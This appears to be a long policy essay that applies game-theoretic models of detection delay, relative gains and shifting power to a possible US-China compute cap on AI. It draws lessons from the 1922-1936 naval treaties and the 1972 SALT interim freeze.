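Inspectors need time to discover a violation, so an agreement survives only if neither side can gain too much by cheating before it is caught. Game theory can show how long a delay each rule can withstand and which state would be tempted to cheat first. The evidence is mostly theoretical, and the payoffs in the examples are illustrative.

### How much delay each rule can tolerate

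Suppose two states have signed a cap. In any year, a state receives one of four payoffs:

- R if both keep to the cap
- T if it cheats unseen while the other complies
- S if it complies while the other cheats
- P if both race openly

When T is the largest, followed by R, P and S, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state would rather cheat than comply, but both prefer mutual restraint to an open race.

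Suppose that cheating stays hidden for Δ years, after which the other side leaves the agreement and both race for good. Governments discount future benefits at a rate r per year. A cheater receives T during the delay and P from then on, while a state that complies receives R throughout. Restraint pays if

R ≥ T × (1 − e^(−rΔ)) + P × e^(−rΔ)

Solving for the delay gives

Δ ≤ (1/r) × ln[(T − P) / (T − R)]

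In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) derives the same condition using different symbols. S, the payoff from being cheated, doesn't appear in the condition because a cheater never receives it, but a state that fears being cheated for long may refuse to sign.

Suppose again that state A has nine times as much compute as state B. Safely managed AI is worth 100 a year to the two states together, and a cap divides this in proportion to the compute it allows each. An open race would divide it 90 to 10 but cause each state 50 in expected harm from accidents and conflict, so racing is worth 40 to A and −40 to B. Undetected cheating is worth 300 a year to either state, and being cheated is worth −300. Both states discount future gains and losses at 10 per cent a year.

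| Rule | A's yearly payoff | B's yearly payoff | Longest delay before A cheats | Longest delay before B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling | 50 | 50 | 5 months | 37 months |
| Ratio cap of 5:3 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 11 months | 31 months |
| Ratio cap of 5:1 | 83 | 17 | 22 months | 22 months |
| Ratio cap of 9:1 | 90 | 10 | 26 months | 19 months |

Under an equal ceiling, A's condition fails first, because the agreement improves A's position only from 40 to 50 and A has little to lose if the deal collapses. Under a 9:1 cap, B's condition fails first, because B gives up 290 a year by not cheating and A gives up 210. Different payoffs would move the balance point away from 5:1, but a state's tolerance for delay always rises with its share of the deal and falls with what it expects from a race.

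The danger of racing matters as much as the ratio. If the harm from racing were less than 40 for each state, A would do better in a race than under an equal ceiling and would refuse to sign even with perfect inspections. If the harm were 100 for each, the equal ceiling would hold with a delay of up to 26 months instead of five.

Slow inspections therefore make terms that favour the stronger side more likely. If detection takes a year, A would cheat under both the equal ceiling and the 5:3 cap, so only the more unequal caps are worth negotiating. Fearon argues more generally that the less a state loses by having no agreement, the more likely it is that only agreements favouring that state can be enforced. China would need fast detection to get a nearly equal cap, but it also has more to fear from inspectors counting its chips.

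If inspectors are fast enough to enforce several deals, the parties still have to choose one. Governments that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose A insists on 9:1, B insists on an equal ceiling, and neither concedes at once. With the payoffs above, Fearon's formula gives an expected stalemate of almost seven years. Doubling the discount rate to 20 per cent would halve the stalemate, but it would also halve every delay in the table.

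A stronger state may welcome a stalemate if it expects its rival to weaken first. Fearon quotes a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles concluded that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. American officials who expect export controls to weaken China could reason the same way about a cap on compute.

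### When cheating leaves a lasting lead

The repeated game assumes that once cheating is discovered, both sides return to the race they would have had without an agreement. This is too optimistic for AI, because a state that has secretly trained better models for a year keeps them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this lasting lead in their model of two AI companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They think the model may also apply to the United States and China. In it, safety research advances at a fixed speed. As the best AI model moves further beyond what that research can handle, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes more likely. Each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so a company that races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing in response.

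If the risk is low, restraint cannot last however short the delay, while at high risk it can survive any delay. At intermediate risks, restraint can last only if the delay is below a cutoff, which rises steeply with the risk. With the profit and safety values from one of their examples and a constant risk above the safe level, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. But an open race remains possible at every delay, since neither company gains by slowing down alone if the other will race regardless.

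The restraint in this model resembles an equal ceiling. The leader slows or stops until the follower catches up, and both then advance at the speed of safety research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and stay ahead.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a race with a single winner. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of losing at zero. The agreement is stable if

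value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent.

The same test applies to signing. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race would expect a payoff of 1.08 from racing and so would reject an agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. Here, those concessions would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by more than 8 per cent. They acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe is unrealistic. A state that would much rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe has more reason to risk a race than their formula implies.

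Some researchers doubt that AI gives states a reason to cheat. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns 5 points to each side for mutual restraint and only 3 to a side that races while its rival holds back. T is then smaller than R, so the length of the delay wouldn't matter. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that even states that care only about their own power would do better to control development together. Both arguments depend on governments seeing the danger the same way these researchers do. A serious accident could change a government's estimate of the danger and so take it out of a Prisoner's Dilemma it was in the year before.

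### Refusing a deal because the rival gains more

The calculations so far assume that a state cares only about its own payoff. In the late 1980s the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also fear relative gains, because a partner that benefits more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap.

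In the earlier example, an equal ceiling leaves A 10 better off than an open race would, and B 90 better off. A's utility is then 10 − 80k, so A refuses the deal if k is above one-eighth, even though it would gain from it. Under a 5:3 cap, A gains 22.5 and B gains 77.5, and A refuses if k is above about 0.4. Under a 9:1 cap, each gains 50, so k has no effect. Concern for relative gains is therefore mainly an obstacle to equal ceilings. B objects to 9:1 for other reasons, such as status and the expectation of growth.

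Grieco's argument is strongest when only two states matter. If both care only about the gap between them, every gain for one is a loss for the other and no deal is possible. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, shows that the problem is much smaller with more competitors. Suppose A gains 40 from a deal and B gains 60, while two other states gain nothing. A falls 20 behind B but moves 40 ahead of each of the others, so it would lose more ground overall by refusing the deal than by signing. This result helps little with AI, because no third country is close enough to the United States and China for either to worry much about falling behind it.

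*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) attributes states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. A government that wants only to be safe and rich will still worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could use it to attack or coerce it. This worry is greatest when the prize is decisive, because the loser might never get a chance to recover. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Officials who believe this have reason to refuse even a small shift in a rival's favor.

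Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the matter in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about the gap in gains.

Fearon finds little evidence of the relative-gains problem in the trade disputes that its proponents usually cite. Governments bargained hard over shares, but mostly to help their own industries rather than because they feared a partner would later threaten them. That criticism has less force for AI, where both governments openly discuss the military uses of a lead. Fearon also points out that relative gains can block a deal only if the parties can't divide its benefits so that their present bargaining power is preserved. A ratio cap near the existing ratio comes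 close to such a division, at least at the time of signing.

### Promises that outlast the balance of power

A ratio that matches the balance of power today may not match it in ten years. Fearon treats the relative-gains problem as a commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself not to exploit an advantage it gains later. Ordinary retaliation doesn't solve this problem, because a threat to race if the other side cheats works while the threatening state is strong but may no longer work by the time the other side wants to cheat.

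Suppose A and B sign a permanent 9:1 cap, which gives B 10 a year. B then builds better chip factories and trains more researchers, neither of which the cap limits. If s is the percentage that B could win in an open race and d is the cost of the race's dangers, B does better by leaving once

s − d > 10

If d is 50, B stays until it could win 60 per cent of the benefits, but if d is 20, it leaves once it could win 30 per cent. It can withdraw openly, as Japan did from the naval treaties in the 1930s.

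A state that expects to grow stronger won't accept a permanent ratio based on its present weakness, and a state that expects to decline won't trust one, because the rising state will want to leave just when it has become too strong to punish. The declining state may prefer to use its advantage while it lasts, for example by racing ahead or by cutting off its rival's supply of chips. Limiting factories as well as chips would reassure the declining state, but the rising state would also have to give up its future growth.

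A ratio that changed on a schedule could reduce the problem. If B's share rose in step with what it could win in a race, each state would be better off every year than if it raced, by the full amount of the danger. But the parties would have to agree on a forecast. The United States may expect export controls to widen the gap, while China may expect its own chip industry to close it. With a short agreement and a fixed date for renegotiation, they would need to agree on less about the future. According to Fearon, both sides would also have less reason to hold out for better terms, since the terms wouldn't bind them for long.

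### What would end the laggard's temptation to sprint

A weaker state might also race because its rival has paused. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this kind of temptation with pairs of volunteers playing rival technology companies. In each of about ten rounds, they chose safe or unsafe development, and whoever had taken the most steps by the end won. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. Volunteers in a short game are only weak evidence about governments, but their behaviour fits a recent model of states.

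Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to maximise safety. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The model has four parameters:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
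- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, where 1 equals the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build one

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for everyone. The game has one of four outcomes, depending on the parameters. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

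The laggard will join a frontrunner that has paused if the cost of catastrophe is at least

C = (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1

where W is the winner's advantage, σ is the uncertainty, and p is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both behave alike. Using this and the paper's other formulas, the next table shows how high the cost must be for each outcome.

| Gap | Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race | Only the laggard races | Both can pause |
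|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | Below 1.6 | Never | Above 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.6 | Above 1.6 |

With no gap between the two states, a mutual pause is possible once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But until that ratio reaches 8.9, each state will still race if it expects the other to, so inspections and diplomacy could decide the outcome. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches 3.6, even if it knows that the frontrunner has paused. Inspections can't stop it, because it isn't racing out of mistrust.

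The lagging state stops racing when it fears catastrophe enough, and the further behind it is, the greater that fear must be. In this example, racing multiplies a state's chance of winning by 1.6 if it is level with its rival, and by up to 4.5 if it is far behind. Cutting off the laggard's chips would widen the gap, so it would have to fear catastrophe more before it paused. Sinha reaches the same conclusion in The New Indian Express, and criticises Amodei's September essay for giving three paragraphs to chip controls and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Sharing such data could make China's leaders more worried, and a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would reduce the winner's advantage.

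The thresholds are less certain than the direction of these effects. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, the first threshold in the table rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The gap has no unit, so no one can say whether a 9:1 ratio in compute corresponds to a gap of 0.2. Roussel and colleagues also list as a limitation that states choose only once in the model, since real states could change course as the technology develops. The model has no delay in detection, so it can't be used to estimate how fast inspections would have to be.

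Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that states have founded since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and Trump rejects such fears. The model's result depends at least as much on what China's leaders believe, which polls of Americans don't measure.

### What compliance rates show

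States mostly keep their treaties, but this may be only because most treaties require little change in their behavior. As Fearon reports, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments choose how deep an agreement goes, meaning how much it changes what they would otherwise do, and agree only to what they expect to be able to enforce. High compliance may therefore not show that these models exaggerate the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues noted that American and Soviet arms agreements had not greatly changed either side's weapons policies.

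Years of compliance with a shallow cap would not be evidence that states would obey a deeper one, because a shallow cap leaves little to gain by cheating. In the repeated game, if unseen cheating were worth 110 a year instead of 300, the equal ceiling would hold with a detection delay of up to 18 months instead of five. Compliance with a per-run ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have been excellent in 2026, since most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that, but it would not have shown whether Anthropic, or any state, would obey a ceiling of 10²⁴.

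The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had already made the opposite case in 1993. They thought researchers greatly overestimated deliberate cheating. They argued that governments would hardly put so much effort into drafting and monitoring treaties unless they expected the commitments to constrain themselves and others. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time states need to adapt, and preferred helping states comply over punishing them. Under an AI cap, states could honestly disagree about many things, such as who must count a rented chip or how many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip.

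Fearon accepts that compliance rates are biased evidence, because governments that expect cheating may never start serious negotiations. But if fear of cheating had prevented very valuable agreements, leaders should have been unhappy about it and looked for better ways to monitor one another. He therefore examines American and Soviet arms control throughout the 1950s and 1960s, including the years without treaties. Poor monitoring did block some cooperation before satellites, but he considers disagreement over the terms the larger obstacle. Many American officials in the 1950s doubted that they could verify an agreement, but they also thought the United States would be safer with an arms build-up.

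## The naval ratios of 1922 to 1936

From 1922 to the end of 1936, five governments limited their largest warships according to a fixed ratio, without inspections. No other explicit ratio among great powers has lasted as long. The governments argued much more about the terms than about cheating, and Japan left by giving the notice the treaty required.

### The terms agreed in Washington

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that they could hardly afford. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three powers scrap the capital ships they were building and start no more for ten years. The United States and Britain would keep about 500,000 tons each and Japan 300,000. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* calls this proposal an "anchor"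 because it set the standard for the rest of the talks.

The treaty of February 1922 kept Hughes's ratio and raised the totals by 5 per cent. Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of US limit | Capital ships kept at first | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Share of US limit |
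|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 18 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 22 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 10 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 60,000 | 44% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 10 | 60,000 | 44% |

The treaty listed by name the capital ships each power could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap all their others, finished or not. They had six months to make these ships unfit for war and another year to sink them or break them up, though each country could turn one into a target ship instead.

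A list of named ships is easy to check, but the listed fleets matched the ratio only roughly. After a few early replacements, Britain would have about 559,000 tons and the United States 526,000. The fleets would reach the agreed proportions only as the powers replaced their old ships. Thomas Buckley notes in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that the treaty did not really intend Anglo-American parity before 1942.

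The limits on individual ships were the same for every power. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and each power could build as many cruisers as it liked.

Hughes's proposal to stop building at once made the baseline date important. Japan had hurried to finish the 33,800-ton battleship *Mutsu* and refused to scrap it. To compensate, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, although the two countries scrapped six older ships when the additional ones were ready.

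Estimates of what Japan gave up differ widely. Buckley reports that Japan would have had 90 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage by 1928 if all three powers had completed their programmes. Major Jon Hoffman, who taught history at the US Naval Academy and favoured naval arms control, puts the figure without a treaty at 55 per cent. Buckley and Hoffman presumably assume different amounts of further building. The treaty cut Japan's relative strength by a third on Buckley's figure, but raised it slightly on Hoffman's.

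### What ten percentage points were worth

The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907. Sadao Asada, who studied its records for the Goldstein and Maurer volume, explains that its planners expected an attacking fleet to need at least 50 per cent more strength than the defender. A 10:7 ratio would give the United States an advantage of 43 per cent, which was too small for an attack, but 10:6 would raise it to 67 per cent, which was enough.

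American planners calculated in much the same way. Japanese intelligence learned that the US Navy wanted a superiority of at least three to two before it sent its main fleet across the Pacific. If Japan had 60 ships for every 100 American ships, the US Navy would need 90 and have ten to spare. If Japan had 70, the US Navy would need 105, more than it had. The United States could not expect to relieve the Philippines if the ratio was above 66.7 per cent, and Japan could not expect to stop an American fleet if it was below that, so no ratio could reassure both navies.

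A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War makes the difference look larger still. Suppose that all ships are equally good and that each can fire at any enemy ship. Each fleet then loses ships in proportion to the number firing at it:

dA/dt = −cB and dB/dt = −cA

It follows that A² − B² stays constant during the battle, so fighting strength increases with the square of the number of ships. A fleet with 60 per cent of its opponent's ships has only 36 per cent of its strength, and a fleet with 70 per cent has 49 per cent. If 100 American ships fought 60 Japanese ships to the end, 80 American ships would survive. If they fought 70 Japanese ships, 71 would survive. The formula ignores range, weather and luck, but it shows why going from 60 to 70 per cent, which requires only a sixth more ships, could increase a fleet's strength by more than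 a third.

Nobody has found a similar square law for compute. If the lead in time is what matters, the same ten-point increase matters much less in AI. Raising the weaker side from 60 to 70 per cent of the leader's compute shortens the lead by less than a month if effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, and by just under three months if it doubles each year.

### The bargain over bases

Two unrelated admirals named Kato held opposite views in the Japanese delegation. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led it, had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was certain to lose a building race against the United States, and he considered avoiding war with America the essence of national defence. Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert, believed that Japan had a right to full equality and that 70 per cent was the lowest ratio it could accept.

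Kato Tomosaburo cared more about American bases in the Philippines and Guam than about a few points in the ratio. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that he accepted 60 per cent but wanted a concession in return. The three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific or enlarge the repair facilities and coastal defences already there.

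The freeze on fortifications covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups for Japan. Hawaii, Singapore and Japan's home islands were exempt. Without large docks and fuel stores in the western Pacific, the US Navy could not easily use its numerical superiority near Japan. John Maurer, in his chapter of the volume, concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the region. Neither Britain nor the United States had wanted to pay for strong bases there, so the concession cost them little money.

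Hughes also knew how far Japan would go. A codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese diplomatic cables, and Yardley later published a telegram of 28 November 1921 in which Tokyo told its delegates to try for 10:6.5 and, if necessary, accept 10:6 with a freeze on Pacific defences. Hughes could therefore refuse anything above 60 per cent without much fear that Japan would walk out.

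It is uncertain how much the codebreaking changed the outcome, because Japan had revealed its position in other ways. In mid-November Kato Tomosaburo had publicly asked for only "slightly greater than 60 percent", according to a telegram in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*. Asada believes that Kato had decided to accept Hughes's plan as soon as he heard it. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) reports that naval leaders in Tokyo advised Kato that the conference had to succeed because Japan couldn't compete with the United States in numbers. The decoded cables probably did more to help Hughes refuse a compromise of 65 percent than to help him obtain a treaty.

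### Why France objected

France wanted equality with Japan and asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, but got half that, the same as Italy. According to Joel Blatt's chapter on France, the Americans had at first put France level with Japan, but Britain wanted a fleet equal to the Japanese and French fleets combined. The final limits gave Japan and France a combined 490,000 tons, just below Britain's 525,000. If France had received Japan's allowance, the total would have been 630,000. Negotiators setting a ratio among several states thus have to consider possible alliances when they choose each number, which is one reason a treaty between only two powers is simpler.

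The French navy did not plan to use its capital ship allowance. It wanted cruisers, destroyers and submarines to protect the route from North Africa, which colonial troops would take to France in a war with Germany. Gabriel Guist'hau, the navy minister, said he would not spend a centime on new capital ships. Parity with Italy bothered the French more. They could accept it in principle only if the common limit was too high for Italy to afford, while Italy wanted the lowest possible limit. An equal ceiling on compute would raise the same issue, because a high ceiling would leave the richer party ahead in practice.

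Hughes warned the French premier, Aristide Briand, that the conference might fail if France refused. Briand gave in on capital ships two days later, but he would not apply the same ratio to smaller vessels. France insisted on 330,000 tons of light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain then refused any limit on its cruisers, which it needed to hunt submarines. Buckley thinks Britain would probably have blocked a cruiser limit anyway and was happy to let France take the blame.

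The treaty hardly affected French naval plans, but it helped bring down Briand's government in January 1922. Parliament ratified it the following year with a reservation that the ratios did not reflect each power's maritime interests and could not apply to other kinds of ship.

### The race in smaller ships

Hughes said that the treaty "absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments. Within a few years, Britain and Japan were racing to build cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The largest cruiser it permitted soon became the standard design. According to Hoffman, by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and the United States had 155,000. Japan's total was therefore 138 per cent of the American total.

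Japanese planners hoped to use smaller ships to improve the battleship ratio before the main battle. Large submarines would attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and heavy cruisers would wear it down further. If they sank one in seven American battleships, Japan's battleship fleet would go from 60 to 70 per cent of the size of the American one. Kato Kanji, who took command of the Combined Fleet in 1926, tried to make up for the shortage of ships with relentless night exercises. Four cruisers collided during one of these exercises in August 1927, causing 120 casualties.

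The treaty also sped up the development of aircraft carriers. It allowed each power to convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers, and the United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, which became *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Hoffman argues that the ban on new battleships made the three largest navies spend more on carriers than they otherwise would have. As late as 1934, when it could plan for the end of the treaties, the US Navy asked for seven battleships and one carrier. Carriers proved far more useful than battleships in the Second World War. A limit on training compute could similarly push developers towards methods that turn out to matter more than additional compute.

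The race moved to smaller ships, but Maurer considers the cruiser competition much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced, in which each generation of ships was larger than the last.

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller ships as well. Britain wanted 50 to 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, and the Americans refused to accept so many. The conference collapsed over this before it reached Japan's ratio. Asada's account shows that Japan would have been the next obstacle. Its delegates had informally offered to accept 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, but Osumi Mineo, the vice-minister in Tokyo, ordered them to withdraw the offer.

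### Different ratios for different ships

The powers tried again in London in 1930. Kato Kanji, now chief of the naval general staff, told the press that a 70 per cent fleet was purely defensive and could not threaten anyone (Papers Past, *Japan's Main Claim*). The negotiators eventually gave Japan a different share for each type of ship. The table combines figures from Asada and Hoffman.

| Type of ship | What Japan wanted | What it got |
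|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 70% of the US total | 60%, but slightly over 70% in practice until 1936 |
| Light cruisers and destroyers | 70% overall for all these smaller ships | 70% |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the US |
| All of these together | 70% | Just under 70% |

Under the exception for heavy cruisers, the United States kept its right to a larger force but promised not to complete three of the ships before the treaty expired. American negotiators could therefore tell the Senate that Japan had accepted 60 per cent, while Japanese negotiators could tell Tokyo that they had obtained 70 per cent.

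Japan's naval staff nevertheless protested, and one of its main complaints was about submarines, even though Japan had won full parity in them. Parity was of little value because Japan did not plan to use its submarines against American ones. It needed enough of them to attack battleships across a wide ocean, and the treaty allowed a third fewer than it had asked for. In heavy cruisers, by contrast, the staff cared mainly about the ratio.

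Compute also has both kinds of use. A government defending its networks against a rival's AI needs to know how much compute the rival has, while the absolute amount matters more for running hospitals or factories. A single ratio for all of a country's chips could therefore be generous for one purpose and too strict for another.

The first article of the London treaty (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) also extended the ban on new battleships to 1936. France and Italy refused any limits on their smaller ships, so Britain insisted on an escalator clause. This let any of the three main parties exceed its limit if an outside power's shipbuilding threatened it, and the other two could then increase their fleets in proportion. The clause preserved the ratio, but it meant that shipbuilding by a country outside the limits could lead to increases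 in all three totals.

### The split in the Japanese navy

On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent in Washington, Kato Kanji shouted in tears, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." Over the next decade, the navy split into two camps. The treaty faction, mostly officers in the navy ministry, believed that Japan could not win a building race and so benefited from limits on richer rivals. The fleet faction, strongest in the naval general staff and at sea, wanted to end the limits as soon as possible.

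The treaty faction lost its strongest leader when Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923. By then he had reluctantly approved a new defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy and treated war as inevitable. The naval reductions had also damaged careers. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous class.

With the emperor's encouragement, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the naval staff in 1930 and accepted the London compromise. The fleet faction accused the government of interfering with the military's right of supreme command. In November an assassin shot Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds. Osumi became navy minister in 1933 and forced many of the leading treaty supporters into retirement.

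### Compliance without inspectors

Neither the Washington treaty nor its successor provided for inspections. Buckley thinks this left room for small and large violations, and dates most of the serious ones to the 1930s. The best-known cases involve the size of ships rather than their number. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the displacement of some new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, almost a third of the legal maximum. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also about 3,000 tons too heavy. Britain protested that the United States had gone too far in modernising its old battleships.

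These violations didn't add ships to anyone's fleet, and Hoffman finds no sign that they affected the outcome of battles. Spies and naval attachés could count battleships fairly easily but couldn't weigh them. Japan began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 72,000 tons, in 1934 but laid the keel only in 1937, after the limits had expired. Writers sometimes still cite the ship as proof of cheating.

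Compliance with the battleship limits is better evidence that caps can restrain states than compliance with a treaty that requires no change. By Hoffman's count, the powers had to scrap 66 ships, although most were obsolete or unfinished. Bruce Berkowitz, an arms control analyst, has suggested that tight budgets would have stopped the battleship race anyway. Maurer disagrees, arguing that three of the American battleships might have been finished within another 18 months and that President Harding expected to win support for building the rest if the talks failed.

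The United States complied easily with most of its other limits because Congress would not pay for more ships. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines. By 1936 Japan had 79,000 tons of carriers, close to its limit of 81,000, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own limit. Japan therefore had at least 93 per cent of American carrier tonnage, although its limit was 60 per cent of the American one. A cap set as a ratio of actual tonnage would have lowered Japan's limit because the United States built less than it was allowed.

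### Why Japan left

In 1934 the Japanese navy demanded a common upper limit, the same maximum tonnage for each of the leading navies. The United States insisted on keeping the ratios. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, and walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. Britain had offered to replace the ratios with limits on the size and guns of each type of ship, and in March Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty of roughly that kind. Japan did not sign, and from the end of the year it was free of all naval limits.

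The strategic explanation is that Japan's aims had outgrown a defensive fleet. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the military feared that a stronger and more nationalist China would threaten its position there. Maurer argues that the Washington system could not accommodate these ambitions. Buckley adds that Hughes had tied the ratio to agreements on China and the Pacific, whereas the conferences after 1922 dealt only with ships. Technology also made the old bargain less attractive. By 1929 Japanese planners believed that long-range cruisers could connect America's scattered bases, which weakened the protection offered by the freeze on fortifications. But the navy had wanted at least 70 per cent long before the army seized Manchuria, so new ambitions can explain only why the demand became more urgent.

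Asada's evidence favours a domestic explanation. Even the treaty faction wanted 70 per cent in smaller ships. In 1928 a committee dominated by its supporters called this ratio absolutely necessary, in the same report that judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan. Kato Tomosaburo overruled the navy in 1922 and Hamaguchi did so in 1930, but no one did in 1934. By then their allies had lost power, and many officers resented the inferior rank that the ratio implied. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) likewise asks why the government adopted such a risky demand from its navy.

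Economic conditions help explain why Japan signed and why it left. In 1921 it was in a recession, and its leaders expected American shipyards to outbuild theirs. After 1929 the collapse of world trade discredited Japanese politicians who had promised that cooperation with the West would bring prosperity, as David Armstrong notes in his chapter on China. The American threat to outbuild Japan had also become less convincing. Hoffman estimates that US naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level, and President Hoover requested no new ships.

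Costlow, who is sceptical of arms control, blames the treaties for some of this restraint, because Congress was reluctant to fund ships that the next conference might abolish. He also argues that slow rearmament in Britain and the United States tempted Japanese leaders to think they could catch up. Hoffman replies that Congress would have spent just as little without a treaty and that the limits at least slowed Japan. Kato Tomosaburo's original fear proved correct. By 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan, and in September 1941 a Japanese government document gave the growth of the US Navy as a reason to attack soon.

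The domestic explanation has the best direct evidence, because the navy's own records show that governments rejected its demands in 1922 and 1930. It explains less well why the hardliners won in the early 1930s. The conflict in China, the Depression and anger over the London treaty all strengthened them within a few years of one another, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

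## Nuclear treaties: from unequal numbers to equal ceilings

Japan, the weaker power, resented its lower number in the naval treaties. Fifty years after the Washington conference, the United States agreed to keep fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, although it was ahead in other parts of the nuclear balance. The Senate told the president not to accept a lower limit again, and every later agreement on long-range nuclear forces set the same limits for both countries.

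### The unequal freeze of 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on which Amodei models his speed limit for AI. One restricted defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, imposed a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A launcher is an underground silo or submarine tube that holds one missile.

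| | United States | Soviet Union | US as share of Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 | 65% |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 | 89% |
| Submarine launchers, upper limit | 710 | 950 | 75% |
| Modern missile submarines, upper limit | 44 | 62 | 71% |

Under the Interim Agreement, each side could reach its upper limit for submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at about 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, so the American total was 73 per cent of the Soviet one. These figures come from the treaty text and official commentary in The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

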